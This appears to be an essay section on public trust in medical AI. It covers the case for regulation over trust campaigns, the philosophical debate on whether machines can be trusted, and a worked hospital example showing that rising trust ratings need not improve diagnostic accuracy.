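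On their account, people who trust make themselves vulnerable to another party's goodwill, and they can do so only if they see reasons to. Others cannot simply require, prescribe or coax trust. They argue against campaigns for public trust because a campaign that fails wastes effort, and one that succeeds without giving people good reasons to trust leaves them exposed to companies that may let them down. Voluntary codes of ethics don't solve the problem, because people must already trust a company to believe that it will follow its own code.

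Their main example is care.data, a scheme to reuse English patients' medical records for research and other purposes. In 2013 people objected to the involvement of commercial companies and the loss of privacy, and the NHS eventually withdrew the scheme. Policymakers often describe this as a lesson about the consequences of losing public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that the public had specific concerns that officials did not take seriously, and that better publicity would not have addressed them.

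They also question whether trust is generally lacking. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, participants were largely positive about what machine learning and other new technology could do for health care, but worried about profiteering and wanted regulation. A single question about trust in medical AI would not separate these opinions.

Kerasidou and colleagues would rather build on reliance, by which they mean depending on someone because you can predict what they will do. This doesn't require goodwill, since a company that faces a large enough penalty for selling an unsafe system has a selfish reason to make it safe. Deserved trust may follow, and may well have good effects, but those effects are not the only reason to want it.

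Bashir and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, because in it a large enough penalty keeps systems safe even when users have stopped checking. But real regulators don't catch every violation. If safety costs an extra 0.5 and a regulator catches one unsafe developer in five, the fine has to be more than 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 to have the same effect. Penalties also work badly when nobody can tell whether a system is unsafe, and Kerasidou and colleagues themselves describe gaps in the regulation of medical AI.

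Regulation still requires the public to trust the regulator, so to some extent it only moves the problem. But people can hold a regulator to account in more ways than they can a private company. Courts can review the regulator's decisions, journalists can investigate it and voters can replace the government that appoints its leaders. Regulation also gives people something more specific to believe than "AI is trustworthy". They can ask who tested a system, what the test found and who will compensate them if it harms them.

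A more serious limitation is that a doctor can't tell from a system's approval whether to follow it for the next patient. An approved system may be right in 95 percent of cases, but the doctor still has to recognise the other 5 percent. Regulators therefore need independent measurements of the system's errors, and evidence of whether doctors follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Surveys of public trust could show whether people have noticed an improvement, but a regulator that aimed for a higher score would again be running a campaign to raise trust.

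### Should we speak of trusting machines at all?

Some philosophers think it is already a mistake to speak of trust in machines. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, explain that relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. We can rely on seat belts, heating systems and people in this way. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment.

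In a famous example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that people in Königsberg relied on it in their routines. If he had stayed at home one day, they might have been late, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. A friend who gives away a secret betrays us, because we expected them to care about us or honour a commitment. Durán and Pozzi point out that it would be strange to demand an apology from a car that fails to start.

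Zanotti and colleagues set out the resulting argument about AI:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is sound, AI systems can't be untrustworthy either, because the concept doesn't apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

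In practice, talk of trust may also encourage people to see goodwill in a machine that has none, and to overlook the companies responsible for it. Dorsch and Deroy offer limited support for this concern, since the word "trustworthy" made participants more likely to say that AI cares about people's well-being. They found no sign that the word "reliable" made people less willing to use the technology, and conclude that developers and policymakers could switch to it without any drawback. Their estimate for intention to use is imprecise, however, so it would be more accurate to say that they detected no drawback.

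Defenders of trust in machines usually reject the argument's first premise. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes three alternatives. For Ferrario and his co-authors, we trust something when we rely on it without seeking more information about its abilities, which is close to trust as reduced checking. For Nguyen, trust is relying on something without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope. For Nickel, we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to do its job. If it fails, we blame its designers.

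These accounts fit everyday language better, but they have odd consequences. On these accounts, the people of Königsberg would have trusted Kant as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, even if they thought he cared nothing for them. A parent who trusts a teenager but still checks that they got home safely would not count as trusting them, at least not fully. This suggests that we use the word "trust" for two different attitudes, unquestioning reliance and faith in someone's goodwill.

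Zanotti and colleagues accept a similar conclusion. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core, and think trust in AI should take account of the values involved in a system's design and use. Reliability alone does not reflect these values. For example, a recruitment system might reliably select the candidates a company's managers would have chosen, and so reproduce their prejudice against older applicants. An applicant would have good reason not to call this system trustworthy, even though it is reliable.

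*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (2022), an interview study about the diagnosis of rare diseases, discusses "indirect trust", in which people trust an AI system because they trust those who develop and regulate it. Interviewees pointed out that people also need to trust the tool's performance.

Viehoff notices a drawback of restricting the word "trust" to people. If machines are not the kind of thing we can trust, we cannot distrust them either. Distrust includes a criticism that a mere lack of trust does not. We distrust a friend who has revealed a secret, but we merely don't trust our doctor to repair a car. People who are told that they cannot distrust a recruitment system may therefore lose a familiar way to object to it. Philosophers who reject trust in machines can answer that the applicant should distrust the company, which is able to respond to criticism.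 That works well if it is clear who is responsible, which it may not be when a dozen companies supplied the data, the model and the software.

Ferrario now tries to avoid the dispute by starting from reliance. He treats trust as a property of appropriate reliance that measures its efficiency. On this account, a doctor who monitors a system less but gets the same benefit from it trusts it more. A doctor might also monitor less because of exhaustion. Ferrario excludes such cases by requiring that people rely on a system because of its objective capabilities. To apply that requirement, researchers would still have to find out why the doctor monitors the system less.

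Calling the attitude "confidence" instead of "trust" would not settle whether designers should use it to influence people. A company that uses a warm tone to increase "confidence" in its drafting system does the same thing as one that uses it to increase "trust". But the philosophers' distinction affects what researchers should ask. They could replace one question about trust in AI with separate questions about whether the system works, whether its developer cares about users and who will put things right after a mistake.

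### The measures each position needs

Suppose a hospital gives its diagnostic system a warmer voice but doesn't change its advice. Researchers compare 100 cases from before the change with 100 similar cases from afterwards. In all of them the doctor and the system disagree at first, and one of them is right:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Correct advice accepted | 36 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
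| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Final decisions that were correct | 68 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Doctors accepted the system's advice in 68 cases after the change, up from 44, but the number of correct diagnoses did not change. The doctors gained 12 right answers by accepting more good advice and lost 12 by accepting more bad advice. Someone who wants people to use the system more would still call this a success.

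| Position | Main measure | What it would add to the hospital's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trust gets useful systems used | Reliance, and its benefits | Whether doctors who had never used the system start to use it |
| Trust should match trustworthiness | Reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong | Whether doctors know which kinds of case the system gets wrong |
| Designers should support a process of trusting | How trust and reliance change as each side responds | What happens after a doctor corrects the system |
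| Regulation should come first | The system's errors, and whether regulators enforce the rules | Independent tests, and what happens to patients after a mistake |
| Machines cannot be trusted | Reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong | Doctors' trust in the developer and the hospital |

Because trust ratings rose along with the acceptance of bad advice, the hospital could try showing doctors the system's past mistakes. If the ratings had stayed at 4.2, the hospital would have to look for another explanation, such as doctors finding it harder to contradict a friendly voice.
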